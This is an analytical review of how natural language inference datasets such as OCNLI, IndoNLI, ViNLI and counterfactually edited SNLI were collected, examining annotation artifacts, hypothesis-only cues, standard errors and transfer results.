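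Accuracy falls at every step for both models, and Hu and colleagues conclude that multi-hypothesis elicitation and better instructions both make the data more challenging. They do not give sampling errors for these figures, but the table contains enough information to estimate them. If a model has accuracy p on n pairs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For RoBERTa on Single, this is

√(0.789 × 0.211 / 1,919) = 0.0093, or 0.93 percentage points.

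For RoBERTa on Multi it is 0.94 points. The standard error of the difference between them is √(0.93² + 0.94²), or about 1.3 points. The same calculation for each step gives the following drops in accuracy, in points, with standard errors in brackets:

| Change | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Single to Multi | 3.7 (1.4) | 1.6 (1.3) |
| Multi to MultiEncourage | 5.0 (1.3) | 6.0 (1.2) |
| MultiEncourage to MultiConstraint | 2.8 (1.2) | 0.5 (1.2) |

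RoBERTa's drop from asking for three hypotheses is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 1.0. BERT's drop from Single to Multi is clearer, at 2.7 standard errors. RoBERTa dropped a further six points, nearly five standard errors, when Hu and colleagues offered the bonus and asked for variety.

These standard errors are probably too small, because they are calculated as if every pair were independent, and pairs with the same writer or premise are likely to resemble each other. Multi has only about 1,600 premises, compared with about 4,000 for Single. If the true standard errors were 50% larger, BERT's drop from Single to Multi would be less than two standard errors, while the drops from Multi to MultiEncourage would still be about two and a half for BERT and three for RoBERTa.

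Labels in the later conditions are also somewhat less clear-cut. All five votes agreed on 63.5% of the pairs in Multi and 57.2% in MultiEncourage, so some of the models' extra errors may be on ambiguous pairs. But individual labels disagreed with the gold label only 1.9 points more often in MultiEncourage, while RoBERTa's error rate rose by 6.0 points, so ambiguity probably explains less than half of the drop in accuracy. Hu and colleagues measured how well new annotators do on OCNLI only on its test set, which comes entirely from MultiEncourage and MultiConstraint, so there is no such human score for Single or Multi.

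### First, second and third hypotheses

If later hypotheses are harder, accuracy should fall from the first hypothesis written to the third. The table below gives the two models' accuracy for each, along with how often individual labels matched the gold label.

| Condition | Hypothesis | BERT | RoBERTa | Labels matching gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi | first | 74.0% | 77.2% | 90.1% |
| | second | 74.3% | 78.6% | 88.2% |
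| | third | 72.5% | 76.2% | 88.5% |
| MultiEncourage | first | 70.1% | 72.8% | 87.1% |
| | second | 69.6% | 71.7% | 87.3% |
| | third | 66.2% | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| MultiConstraint | first | 68.4% | 73.5% | 87.9% |
| | second | 65.9% | 70.2% | 86.5% |
| | third | 63.1% | 68.7% | 85.6% |

RoBERTa scored lower on third hypotheses than on first ones in all three conditions, by 1.0, 3.4 and 4.8 points. Each gap has a standard error of two points or more, so only the last is convincing on its own. The average gap is 3.1 points with a standard error of about 1.2, which suggests a real but small effect. Human agreement with the gold label was also lower on third hypotheses, by 1.4 points on average.

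The effect is weakest in Multi, the condition that changes only the number of hypotheses. BERT scored 77.3% on Single and 74.0% on Multi's first hypotheses, so most of its 3.7-point drop from Single to Multi appeared before writers had to produce a second hypothesis. The pressure to think further should affect only the later hypotheses, so something else may explain the drop in the first ones. The writers or the premises may have differed between the two conditions. Writers who knew they needed three hypotheses may also have planned all three in advance, but Hu and colleagues did not record how people worked.

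The instructions in MultiEncourage changed the first hypotheses too, and RoBERTa scored 4.4 points lower on these than on Multi's first hypotheses. In these data, telling writers what kind of hypothesis to aim for had a larger effect than asking them for more hypotheses.

### Harder data with the same cues

Hu and colleagues also ran a hypothesis-only test, replacing every premise with the same meaningless word. RoBERTa, trained this way on OCNLI, scored 65.0% on the test set, compared with 38.1% for always choosing the most common label. It scored 64.0% on first hypotheses, 65.6% on second ones and 65.5% on third ones. With about 1,000 items in each group, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so RoBERTa predicted the label about as well from third hypotheses as from first ones.

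OCNLI's test set contains only pairs from the two conditions meant to reduce cues, yet the hypothesis-only score is higher than the 62.0% that Bowman and colleagues measured on MNLI with far more training data. The languages and models differ, so this does not prove that OCNLI has stronger cues. But RoBERTa scored 78.2% on OCNLI with both sentences, and the hypothesis alone provides about two-thirds of its gain over always predicting the most common label, compared with about half on MNLI.

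The researchers ranked words by PMI to see which ones were responsible. These are the three strongest cues in each condition, with the number of their occurrences that have the label shown:

| Condition | Strongest cues |
|---|---|
| Single | "any" (87 of 90), "no" (582 of 750) and "not related" (39 of 42), all for contradiction |
| Multi | "any" (97 of 103), "no" (721 of 912) and "ever" (42 of 46), all for contradiction |
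| MultiEncourage | "any" (198 of 212) and "ever" (131 of 137) for contradiction, "at least" (81 of 91) for entailment |
| MultiConstraint | "at least" (105 of 110) for entailment, two words for "only" (179 of 216 and 207 of 280) for contradiction |

Asking for three hypotheses did not discourage negation. The PMI of "no" with contradiction rose from 0.83 in Single to 0.88 in Multi. The main change was that writers used the word more often. The share of its occurrences that were in contradictions rose only from 78% to 79%, which could be chance. If each occurrence is in a different hypothesis, about 15% of the contradictions in Single contain "no", compared with about 18% in Multi.

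The bonus in MultiEncourage removed "no" from the top three, but "any" and "ever" became more frequent than in Multi. Both often accompany a negative word, as in "not any" or "never", so writers may have kept negating premises in slightly different words.

In MultiConstraint, "only" replaced "no" as a cue for contradiction, a natural substitute because "only" can rule something out without a negator. If the premise mentions a swimming competition, a writer can contradict it by saying that the company only holds table tennis competitions. That sentence is one of the sample contradictions in the English translation of OCNLI's basic instructions, and another sample contradiction contains "any". Hu and colleagues adapted the instructions for each condition, so it is unclear whether the MultiConstraint writers saw those samples. They did see extra contradictions without negators, taken from data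 the team had already collected, and some of these may have used "only". The word is a strong cue, scoring about 15 on the z-test described earlier, well above the threshold of 5 that Gardner and colleagues used on SNLI.

The cap on negators was also fairly loose. It allowed one in three contradictions to contain a negator, which is more than the share of Multi's contradictions that contain "no", although writers could also use other negators.

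Word overlap also remained a cue for entailment in OCNLI, despite the rule that a hypothesis could overlap with its premise by at most 70%. In *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models through Chinese Natural Language Inference*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) searched the dataset for hypotheses whose words all come from the premise, including those that copy an unbroken stretch of it. Of these pairs, 79.5% were entailments, a share similar to MNLI's. If writers understood the rule as a limit on how much of the premise they could repeat, they could still produce such pairs, because a short hypothesis can take all its words from a long premise and repeat less than 70% of it.

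### Problems with the comparison

Hu and colleagues trained their models on XNLI because it was independent of their annotation process. But XNLI's training data is translated from MNLI, so a model trained on it can learn the habits of MNLI's writers, including the use of negation in contradictions. MultiEncourage and MultiConstraint discouraged that use of negation. The models may therefore have scored lower because a cue they had learned was missing, which is one of the three reasons for a low score set out at the start.

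Contradictions containing "no" make up 5.8% of the pairs in Multi. If RoBERTa got all of them right because of that cue and would get only 70% right without it, losing the cue would lower its accuracy by just under two points. Other negators would add to that, so the missing cue could plausibly explain a few of the six points between Multi and MultiEncourage, but probably not all of them.

The 2021 study by Hu and colleagues also suggests that much of the difficulty depends on the training data. On OCNLI's development set, which also comes from MultiEncourage and MultiConstraint, RoBERTa scored 67.4% after training on 50,000 XNLI pairs and 79.1% after training on 50,000 OCNLI pairs. The second figure is about as high as the XNLI-trained model's score on Single. The 12-point gain does not show how much is due to the dataset's cues alone, because training on OCNLI also teaches a model its genres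 and its natural Chinese, which machine translation does not provide.

The four groups of pairs may also not be fully comparable. Hu and colleagues drew all the premises from the same pool of texts, but they do not describe assigning writers to conditions at random. They devised MultiEncourage and MultiConstraint in response to the results from Multi, so some writers may have had more practice by then. The pay rules also changed along with the instructions. The six-point drop after Multi could therefore come from the bonus, the request for diverse inferences, the discouragement of negators or differences between the writers.

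Another weakness affects models trained on OCNLI itself. Many premises appear in both the training and test sets, with different hypotheses. Asking for several hypotheses per label makes this overlap riskier, because one writer may produce near-paraphrases with the same label, which can end up in both sets. When Hu and colleagues removed about 20,000 training pairs whose premises also appear in the development or test set, RoBERTa's test accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.4% and BERT's from 72.2% to 70.3%, according to their notes on the released data.

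Hu and colleagues attribute the 1.8-point difference mainly to the smaller training set, and their other results support that. RoBERTa scored 73.6% with 10,000 training pairs and 2.8 points more with 30,000. If the same proportional increase in data always added the same number of points, going from 30,000 to 50,000 pairs would add about 1.3 points. That leaves about half a point for the shared premises, which is less than the variation between training runs. However, the models in this check saw both the premise and the hypothesis, and Hu and colleagues did not report a hypothesis-only score for the smaller set. The shared premises do not affect the comparison of the four conditions, because those models trained only on XNLI.

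A better experiment would randomly assign writers and premises to the conditions, train a separate model on the same number of pairs from each condition, and test each model on every condition, with and without the premises. The released files record the order of each hypothesis and an identifier for its premise, so researchers could already compare first and third hypotheses without using the same premise in both training and test data. The documented fields do not include the condition, so comparing the four sets of instructions would be difficult.

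### Lay and expert writers in IndoNLI

Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021) followed OCNLI's method to build IndoNLI, an Indonesian dataset, but asked lay and expert writers for two hypotheses per label, or six per premise. The lay writers were 27 computer science students, and the experts were five of the researchers, each with at least seven years of experience in language processing. The experts' pairs are only for testing.

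Each writer received 100 to 120 premises. At six hypotheses per premise, the students should have written 16,200 to 19,440 pairs, but the dataset has only 14,728 from them, so some premises must have fewer than six hypotheses or none. The experts wrote 3,008 pairs, almost exactly the 3,000 that five people would write for 100 premises each.

The main results came from XLM-R, a model pretrained on many languages, which Mahendra and colleagues trained on the students' pairs:

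| | Lay test set | Expert test set |
|---|---|---|
| Average premise length | 20.4 words | 31.1 words |
| Average hypothesis length | 7.7 words | 9.3 words |
| New annotators' accuracy | 85.1% | 89.1% |
| XLM-R accuracy | 82.3% | 70.3% |
| XLM-R accuracy, hypothesis only | 59.8% | 46.0% |
| Most common label | 36.7% | 34.9% |

The model scored 12 points lower on the expert test set than on the lay one, but people found the expert set at least as easy, so noisy labels cannot explain the drop. The evidence of added difficulty is stronger here than for OCNLI, where human agreement fell along with the models' scores. The hypothesis-only score was also much lower on the expert set.

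The number of hypotheses cannot explain why the experts' pairs were harder, because both groups wrote two per label. The experts knew the field, and they were also told to tag the linguistic phenomena in each pair and to spread the pairs across different phenomena. Their premises were longer, often two or more sentences. Any of these differences could have made their pairs harder.

XLM-R's errors suggest that unfamiliar cues also played a part. The model did about equally well on all three labels in the lay set, but in the expert set it got 90.1% of neutral pairs right and only 63.3% of contradictions and 56.6% of entailments. A model that had learned to expect negation in contradictions and many shared words in entailments would tend to label too many pairs without these cues as neutral. The experts used both cues less. For example, entailed hypotheses in the lay test set had a Jaccard word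 overlap of 31.8% with their premises, compared with 21.1% in the expert set.

The same mismatch limits the hypothesis-only result. Mahendra and colleagues acknowledge that the expert set may contain artifacts their models could not learn, because the training data had no expert pairs. The word counts, which do not depend on a trained classifier, also suggest weaker cues in the expert set. For the students, 80% of the occurrences of "tidak", the usual word for "not", are in contradictions, compared with 62% for the experts.

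"Tidak" was also very common in the students' writing. If each occurrence is in a different hypothesis, nearly half of their contradictions contain it, compared with about a fifth of the experts'. The students still relied on negation when asked for two contradictions. Their instructions may have encouraged this, since one suggested strategy was to add words, such as negation words, to the premise. Without a group that wrote one hypothesis per label, we can't tell whether asking for a second hypothesis made the problem better or worse.

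### The cost of writing more hypotheses

Asking for several hypotheses spreads the time spent reading a premise over more pairs, but each further hypothesis may take longer to think of. Khanuja, Dandapat and colleagues (2020) reported this problem from a small pilot in *A New Dataset for Natural Language Inference from Code-mixed Conversations*. Their premises were scenes from Bollywood films in which the characters mix Hindi and English. Seven annotators each wrote two true and two false hypotheses for three conversations of 9 to 13 turns. The researchers observed that people found it difficult to produce many hypotheses, and that the average time per hypothesis rose non-linearly with the number requested.

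This is weak evidence. The paper gives no times, and the pilot as described always asked for four hypotheses, so it is unclear how the researchers compared different numbers of hypotheses. They may have noticed that later hypotheses took longer. Conversations are also harder to work with than single sentences, since the annotators had to go back and forth to check whether a statement was correct.

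Khanuja and colleagues responded by leaving out the longest conversations. They asked for at least two hypotheses for conversations of 20 to 55 words or punctuation marks, and at least four for those of 55 to 130. The resulting data has 600 hypotheses for 150 short conversations and 1,640 for 250 longer ones, averages of 4.0 and 6.6, well above the minimums. Either the writers chose to add more, or several people wrote for the same conversation. The researchers also noticed that hypothesis quality fell as the premises got longer, and that writers often copied sentences from long conversations word for word.

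If later hypotheses do take longer to write, a flat rate per pair pays writers less per hour for the ones that are meant to be harder. OCNLI's writers earned the same basic rate for each pair, which would have given them a reason to write the third hypothesis by a quick formula or leave it out. Paying more for later hypotheses might help, but neither team tested this.

### Later datasets

*ViNLI* (Huynh, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2022) adopted the method for Vietnamese, citing OCNLI and IndoNLI. Its 29 annotators wrote two hypotheses per premise for each of four labels, the usual three plus "other" for sentences unrelated to the premise. The premises were important sentences from about 800 news articles, and the dataset has 30,376 pairs.

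Labels in ViNLI are unusually consistent. All five votes agreed on 77.9% of the checked pairs, compared with about 58% in SNLI and MNLI, and individual labels matched the gold label 94.1% of the time. The "other" label probably raised these figures because it is easy to recognise. The annotators had also trained until at least 95% of their labels agreed with those of two colleagues. New annotators did much better than the best model, a large version of XLM-R, scoring 95.3% against 81.1% on the same sample of pairs with the three usual labels.

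Huynh and colleagues collected no data with one hypothesis per label and reported no hypothesis-only test, so the gap doesn't show whether the second hypothesis helped or how many cues the data contains. They read 100 contradictions and found that 22% used a negative word and 37% replaced a word with its antonym. They had given writers a list of such techniques for contradictions and entailments, which may have made the strategies more varied but could also have tied particular strategies to particular labels. They also describe dividing the pairs at random into training, development and test sets. If they split the data by pair rather than by premise, nearly every test premise would also appear in the training set, because each premise has eight hypotheses.

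For *KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean benchmarks, annotators wrote only one hypothesis per label for each premise. Their instructions were to keep sentence lengths similar across labels, avoid repeating particular words and vary their strategies. Writers in MultiEncourage had similar instructions but wrote three hypotheses per label. The OCNLI results suggest that such instructions matter more for difficulty than the extra hypotheses. However, OCNLI did not include a condition with these instructions and one hypothesis per label, so it is still unclear whether asking for three adds anything once writers have good instructions.

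## Experiments that change what the writer starts from, or replace writing with labelling

OCNLI's four conditions differed in several ways at once, and Hu and colleagues scored them with models trained on other data. Two studies from 2020 came closer to a controlled comparison, because each collected several small datasets and trained a separate model on each. Bowman and colleagues changed what writers were given to start from. Vania and colleagues dropped the writing step and had people label sentence pairs that a program had put together. In a third line of work, people edited finished pairs until the label changed.

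### Five ways to start a hypothesis

Bowman and colleagues collected 8,500 training pairs under each of five protocols, with premises from English Wikipedia:

- Blank boxes: as in MNLI, the writer reads one sentence and fills three empty boxes, one per label. This was the baseline.
- Paragraph premise: the boxes are still empty, but the premise is a whole paragraph, averaging 67 words instead of 23.
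- Boxes pre-filled with the premise: each box holds a copy of the premise, which the writer edits or deletes.
- Boxes pre-filled with a similar sentence: each box holds another Wikipedia sentence, which a program picked because it shares a subject and many words with the premise.
- Contrasting premise: the writer sees the premise next to a similar sentence, and writes one hypothesis that is true only of the premise and one that is false only of the premise.

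The team hoped that paragraphs would allow inferences across sentences, and that pre-filled boxes would save typing and keep the three hypotheses similar. They added the contrasting premise to discourage formulaic hypotheses. For example, a writer could not use "Nobody is at the station" if the other sentence also described people at a station, because it would be false of both.

Nineteen professional annotators worked on the data, about ten on each protocol. They took three to four minutes per prompt on every protocol, so neither pre-filled boxes nor paragraphs changed the time per prompt. At three and a half minutes per prompt, 8,500 pairs take about 165 hours when each prompt yields three pairs. The contrasting-premise protocol would need about 250 hours because each prompt yields only two pairs, an entailment and a contradiction. The team found no intuitive way to ask for neutral hypotheses.

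### Weaker cues at about the same difficulty

The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa models trained on each of the four three-label datasets and tested on new pairs from the same protocol.

| | Blank boxes | Paragraph premise | Pre-filled with premise | Pre-filled with similar sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 57.9% | 48.3% | 40.4% | 45.1% |
| Both sentences | 84.8% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 82.5% |
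| Strongest word cue | "never", contradiction (231 of 255) | "never", contradiction (49 of 67) | "years", neutral (135 of 239) | "refused", contradiction (24 of 28) |

Guessing among three labels gives about 33%, so pre-filling the boxes with the premise cut the hypothesis-only classifier's advantage over guessing by roughly 70%. Each test set had only about 300 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about three points. All three drops from the baseline are still larger than chance would easily produce, but chance could easily produce the gap between the two kinds of pre-filled box.

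Pre-filling probably works because the three hypotheses share most of their words, and a word that appears under every label cannot be a cue. Gardner and colleagues' argument about edits implies the same thing. One writer, given a sentence about a standpoint said to promote deaf people's right to collective space, made a contradiction by changing "promote" to "demote". Pre-filled hypotheses averaged 15 to 17 words, of which 2.5 to 4.3 were not in the premise. Hypotheses written in blank boxes were about 10 words long, of which 2.3 to 4.5 were new. Writers added about as many new words either way, but the pre-filled hypotheses kept more words from the premise.

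Having writers start from a similar sentence removed MNLI's usual cues less thoroughly than having them start from the premise. The hypothesis-only classifier trained on the similar-sentence data scored 50.7% on MNLI's hypotheses, higher than on its own protocol's data and close to the 52.2% scored by the classifier trained on the blank-box data. The classifier trained on data from boxes pre-filled with the premise scored only 39.4% on MNLI. The similar-sentence data therefore still contained MNLI's cues in diluted form, perhaps because writers fell back on their habits when the supplied sentence was awkward to adapt.

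Accuracy with both sentences fell by about two points under each kind of pre-filling, which is within sampling error. These protocols weakened the cues without making the data measurably harder. The paragraph protocol lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, but it is hard to say why, because the team cut every input off at 128 word pieces (words or fragments of words) and nobody measured how well people agreed on the labels. The end of the longest paragraphs therefore never reached RoBERTa.

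The contrasting-premise data has only two labels, so it was compared with an equally large MNLI sample with the neutral pairs removed. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 56.9% on the contrasting-premise data and 62.4% on the MNLI sample, where guessing gives 50%. With both sentences, the scores were 91.6% and 92.4%. The lower hypothesis-only score suggests fewer cues, but the difference is less than two standard errors. Hypotheses containing "only" or "no" were still contradictions about three times out of four, and annotators skipped about 10% of the prompts, the most of any protocol.

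### Transfer to other tasks

Bowman and colleagues cared most about transfer, meaning how much a model gains on other tasks from training on the NLI data first. They trained RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model, separately on each dataset. They then trained a separate copy of each resulting model on each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language understanding benchmark, and averaged the scores.

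| First trained on | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| nothing extra | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| blank boxes | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| paragraph premise | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| pre-filled with premise | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| pre-filled with similar sentence | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| contrasting premise | 69.2 | 66.3 |
| 8,500 pairs sampled from MNLI | 71.0 | 67.6 |
| 8,500 pairs sampled from ANLI's combined set | 70.5 | 67.2 |
| all of MNLI (393,000) | 70.0 | 67.7 |
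| all of ANLI's combined set (1.1 million) | 70.4 | 68.1 |

Every dataset helped, but the data written in blank boxes outperformed all four alternatives with both models. Scores varied little when the team repeated the training, and the team describes the outcome as a genuine negative result.

The RoBERTa gap looks less secure when the scores are split by task. (The published averages seem to be the sum of the eight task scores divided by nine, which does not change the ranking.) Between 62% and 76% of the blank-box model's lead over each alternative comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to, and COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. Each has about 100 validation items. On Winograd, the blank-box model scored 76.9% and the other four scored between 65.4% and 68.3%, a difference of about ten items, and few of the models beat chance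 on this task.

On the four tasks with the largest validation sets, the blank-box model averaged 73.4, the alternatives 72.6 to 73.2, and plain RoBERTa 72.8, so NLI training of any kind made little difference there. Repeating the training measures random variation from training, but not from the choice of test items or of the ten writers, because there was only one dataset per protocol.

The ANLI rows also need careful reading. The sample from ANLI's combined set, which includes hypotheses written to fool a model, transferred slightly worse than the sample from MNLI. But about half of the combined set is SNLI, so this mostly compares MNLI alone with MNLI diluted with SNLI. The full combined set did slightly better than the full MNLI, but it is nearly three times as large.

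### Unchecked labels and shared annotators

The team chose to spend its budget on more examples rather than on relabelling the training pairs, so it is unclear whether the protocols differ in label quality. On an expert-written diagnostic set, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the blank-box model scored 40.5 and the other three-label models scored 31.7 to 35.5. Noisier labels or less useful examples could explain the gap.

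Many annotators also worked under more than one protocol, and the protocols ran one after another. Bowman and colleagues note that this slightly disadvantages the blank boxes, since annotators had received more feedback by the time they reached the later tasks. That makes the blank boxes' lead in transfer more convincing. But the feedback specifically discouraged systematic patterns in the hypotheses, so it may explain some of the improvement in artifacts. This doubt applies most to the paragraph protocol's ten-point drop, because that protocol also left the boxes blank. The 17-point drop for boxes pre-filled with the premise seems too large to explain that way.

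### Labelling sentences that already exist

Labelling a pair takes less time than writing a hypothesis. Vania and colleagues asked whether the time saved would yield enough extra pairs to make up for any loss of quality. They tried two ways of pairing sentences automatically.

The similarity method took a sentence from news text or Wikipedia, retrieved the 1,000 closest sentences by word vectors, and ranked them by features such as shared names, subjects and noun phrases. The team tuned the ranking until an existing NLI model predicted a roughly even mix of labels. The translation method started from WikiMatrix, a collection of Wikipedia sentences matched across languages. The team machine-translated the foreign sentence into English and paired it with the English one. The match is often loose, so the two sentences may agree, conflict or only share a topic.

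Workers on Mechanical Turk then labelled the pairs, while others wrote hypotheses in the MNLI style for comparison. The target pay was $15 an hour. Each dataset built from news cost $1,791, and each one built from Wikipedia cost $1,445.

| | Written, news | Written, Wikipedia | Similar, news | Similar, Wikipedia | Translated, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per pair | $0.40 | $0.30 | $0.175 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
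| Training pairs | 2,734 | 2,740 | 6,627 | 6,174 | 6,189 |
| Individual label matches gold | 78.7% | 76.4% | 72.9% | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| No majority label | 13.1% | 10.0% | 15.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| Word overlap: entailment | 23.5% | 31.2% | 46.6% | 52.7% | 41.3% |
| Word overlap: contradiction | 18.4% | 23.4% | 21.8% | 31.7% | 20.0% |
| Word overlap: neutral | 18.1% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
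| RoBERTa, own test set | 79.4% | 74.2% | 65.8% | 64.9% | 67.1% |
| RoBERTa, average of nine test sets | 56.6% | 53.6% | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| Transfer, change for RoBERTa | +0.3 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −5.3 | −3.7 |
| Transfer, change for BERT | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

Labelling produced more than twice as many pairs as writing for the same money, but annotators agreed less on the labelled pairs. Agreement on the written pairs was also poor, well below MNLI's 88.7%. Vania and colleagues attribute this to the different pool of workers.

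The overlap rows show that the new cue is word overlap. The program did not choose the labels, so it could not tie particular words to them as a writer does. But two sentences that different people wrote for different purposes seldom entail each other unless they say almost the same thing. In one entailed pair, two reports that GrandMet owns Burger King differ only in how they describe another company in the group. In the similarity data, entailed pairs shared about half of their distinct words, and other pairs shared between a fifth and a third. A writer who needs an entailment can instead replace "a woman" with "a person", which keeps the overlap low.

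A hypothesis-only test cannot detect this cue. On the automatically paired data, hypothesis-only classifiers did no better than always choosing the most common label, though Vania and colleagues caution that their training sets were too small for this result to mean much. Some words were still associated with particular labels. In the Wikipedia similarity data, "census" and "population" were associated with contradiction, probably because sentences about the populations of two towns look alike but give different numbers.

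The evidence that writing is still the best known option varies with the text source and the model. On news text, written pairs generalised better than pairs matched by similarity (an average of 56.6% against 52.8% over nine test sets), while on Wikipedia the two did equally well. Three of the nine test sets came from ANLI, where every model was close to chance, so the averages understate the differences on the other six.

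In the transfer tests, which used five SuperGLUE tasks, RoBERTa's average fell four to five points after training on automatic pairs. Most of the largest loss came from a 16-point fall on Winograd, the same tiny task that caused the gap in the five-protocol study. Training on a sample of MNLI also lowered RoBERTa's average, by 1.5 points. BERT gained a little from all five datasets, and its results showed no sign that writing was better. For both models, doubling the number of pairs gave no clear advantage over writing.

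### Taking the label from existing annotations

Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, built a benchmark of 173,460 pairs from five Hebrew datasets made for other tasks, avoiding both free writing and chance pairing. For entailment, they pair an article with its summary, a text with its paraphrase, or a passage with a statement that a language model makes by merging a question and its correct answer. For contradictions, rules edit an entailed hypothesis, for example by swapping a name or a number, and another language model discards failed edits. For neutral pairs, a program picks a hypothesis written for a different document on a similar topic.

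The researchers trained hypothesis-only classifiers on equal amounts of data, where chance is 33.3%. The better classifier scored 42.4% on the new benchmark and 57.8% on a Hebrew translation of MNLI. To reduce the benchmark's score, they had dropped six editing rules, including one that negated the verb, because a classifier could spot the resulting contradictions from the hypothesis alone. They also found that choosing neutral hypotheses at random from distant topics made the label easy to predict, so they chose close matches instead.

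Two native speakers who relabelled 315 items agreed well (Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.76), although contradictions were the hardest for both them and the language models. Word overlap between premise and hypothesis may still be a cue to the label. Contradictions are light edits of entailments, while neutral hypotheses come from other documents and so may share fewer words with their premises. A hypothesis-only test would not detect this difference, as it did not for automatic pairing.

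Transfer to the translated MNLI depended on the source of the training pairs. For generative language models, training on the question-answering and paraphrase pairs raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 on average, while training on pairs from one of the summary datasets lowered them by 0.11 on average.

### Editing finished pairs until the label flips

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, started from finished SNLI pairs. For each pair, workers on Mechanical Turk changed only the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. In a separate task, workers changed only the premise, again to fit each of the other two labels. Workers were told not to make unnecessary changes. For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", a worker turned the entailment "Students are indoors" into a contradiction, "Students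 are on the soccer field".

Three other workers checked each pair, and the researchers settled disagreements and discarded about 9% of the data. Each original pair led to four edited ones, which expanded the training set from about 1,670 pairs to 8,300. In each group of five related pairs, three share the same hypothesis but have different labels, so no word in that hypothesis can predict the label. Any cues in the hypotheses must come from the two edited ones and how they differ from the original.

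| Training data | Original SNLI test | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses | Hypothesis only, original SNLI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% | 60.2% |
| 8,300 pairs, originals plus edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% | 44.0% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% | 69.0% |

The first three columns of scores are for BERT with both sentences. The last is for an older network that saw only the hypothesis. The result is usually summarized as a fall in that network's score from 69% to 44%, but this compares a dataset of half a million pairs with one of 8,300. When the datasets are the same size, the score falls from 60.2% to 44.0%, which is still a large drop.

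After training on all of SNLI, the same network scored 15.4% on the edited premises, far below chance. Each hypothesis there keeps its wording but has one of the two other labels, so a classifier that gets the original label right must get both edited pairs wrong. The expected score is therefore (100 − 69.0) / 2, or 15.5%.

Training on the edited data raised BERT's accuracy by 20 points on edited premises and lowered it by four on ordinary SNLI. The gain is encouraging, but the same workers produced the training edits and the test edits. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) therefore tested on other data in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on all 8,300 original and edited pairs, on five samples of 8,300 plain SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs alone. On MNLI, the model trained with the edits did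 better than the one trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on 8,300 plain SNLI pairs.

Results on most of the diagnostic tests were similar. One test adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which inserts a negation without changing the meaning. On this test, models trained on the 1,700 originals plus the 6,600 extra pairs did worse than models trained on the originals alone.

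Annotation time weakens the case for editing. Huang and colleagues assumed that an edit takes about as long as a new hypothesis and saw no obvious value in buying edits for training. That assumption may have favoured editing. In the pilots for the edited SNLI data, workers spent about four minutes per revised sentence, while the professional annotators in the five-protocol study took three to four minutes to write three hypotheses. Different people did these jobs, but an edit took roughly three times as long as a new hypothesis. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, found that edited yes/no questions helped when an edit cost 0.6 times as much as a new question.

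In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, a language model rewrote the premises of SNLI pairs that contained the strongest two-word cues, and every model on a panel had to approve each edit. A small network trained on a mixture of the new pairs and ordinary SNLI classified both the original and the edited version correctly 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. It still had 88.4% accuracy on ordinary SNLI.

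The test pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs, so this evaluation has the weakness that Huang and colleagues' experiment was designed to remove. The balancing is also incomplete, because the pipeline turned contradictions only into entailments. A phrase such as "nobody is" now appears with each of those two labels half the time but never with neutral, so a classifier can still use it to rule neutral out.

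### Why cleaner data did not train better models

Bowman and colleagues suggest that an open-ended prompt brings out a kind of creativity that is useful for training, and that artifacts are a tolerable side effect. They inferred this from the scores and did not measure creativity. Their suggestion fits what others found about edited data, which contains several variants of each scene and so gives a model less to learn from than the same number of examples about different scenes. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in the edited set and 60,200 in plain SNLI of the same size.

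Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, sorted the edits to SNLI by type, such as inserting a phrase, replacing a word or changing a number, and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. After training on insertions, the model scored 79.3% on other insertions but only 67.8% on word replacements, compared with 75.2% on word replacements after training on the same amount of unedited SNLI. Adding more types of edit without adding more data raised accuracy on MNLI. Edited data outperformed unedited SNLI only below about 2,000 examples, which suggests that workers kept repeating the same few kinds of edit.

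Their explanation is that editing teaches a model to attend to what changes and ignore what stays the same. If workers always change the verb, the model learns to ignore numbers. In a simplified linear model, they show that editing does worse than no editing when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the total signal from the features that determine the label.

Repetitive edits can also create cues. Joshi and He found that hypotheses with a negation word were even more likely to be contradictions in the edited data than in the original pairs. Kaushik and colleagues list "no" among the ten words that workers most often inserted when turning an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction. The edited data can therefore have weaker hypothesis cues overall but a stronger link between one word and one label, which would explain the poor results on the negation test.

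Lack of variety cannot explain the failure of automatic pairing, since those hypotheses were sentences from real news and encyclopedia articles. Noisy labels and the overlap cue are more likely causes. Another possible explanation for the weak results is that relying on the cues raises test scores. MNLI's writers shared many habits with SNLI's, so a model that learns from plain SNLI to treat "no" as a sign of contradiction gains some points on MNLI that a model trained on cleaner data does not. This probably accounts for part of the disappointing results on MNLI, but it doesn't explain the results on the negation test, where the cue is misleading and the edited data should have had the advantage.

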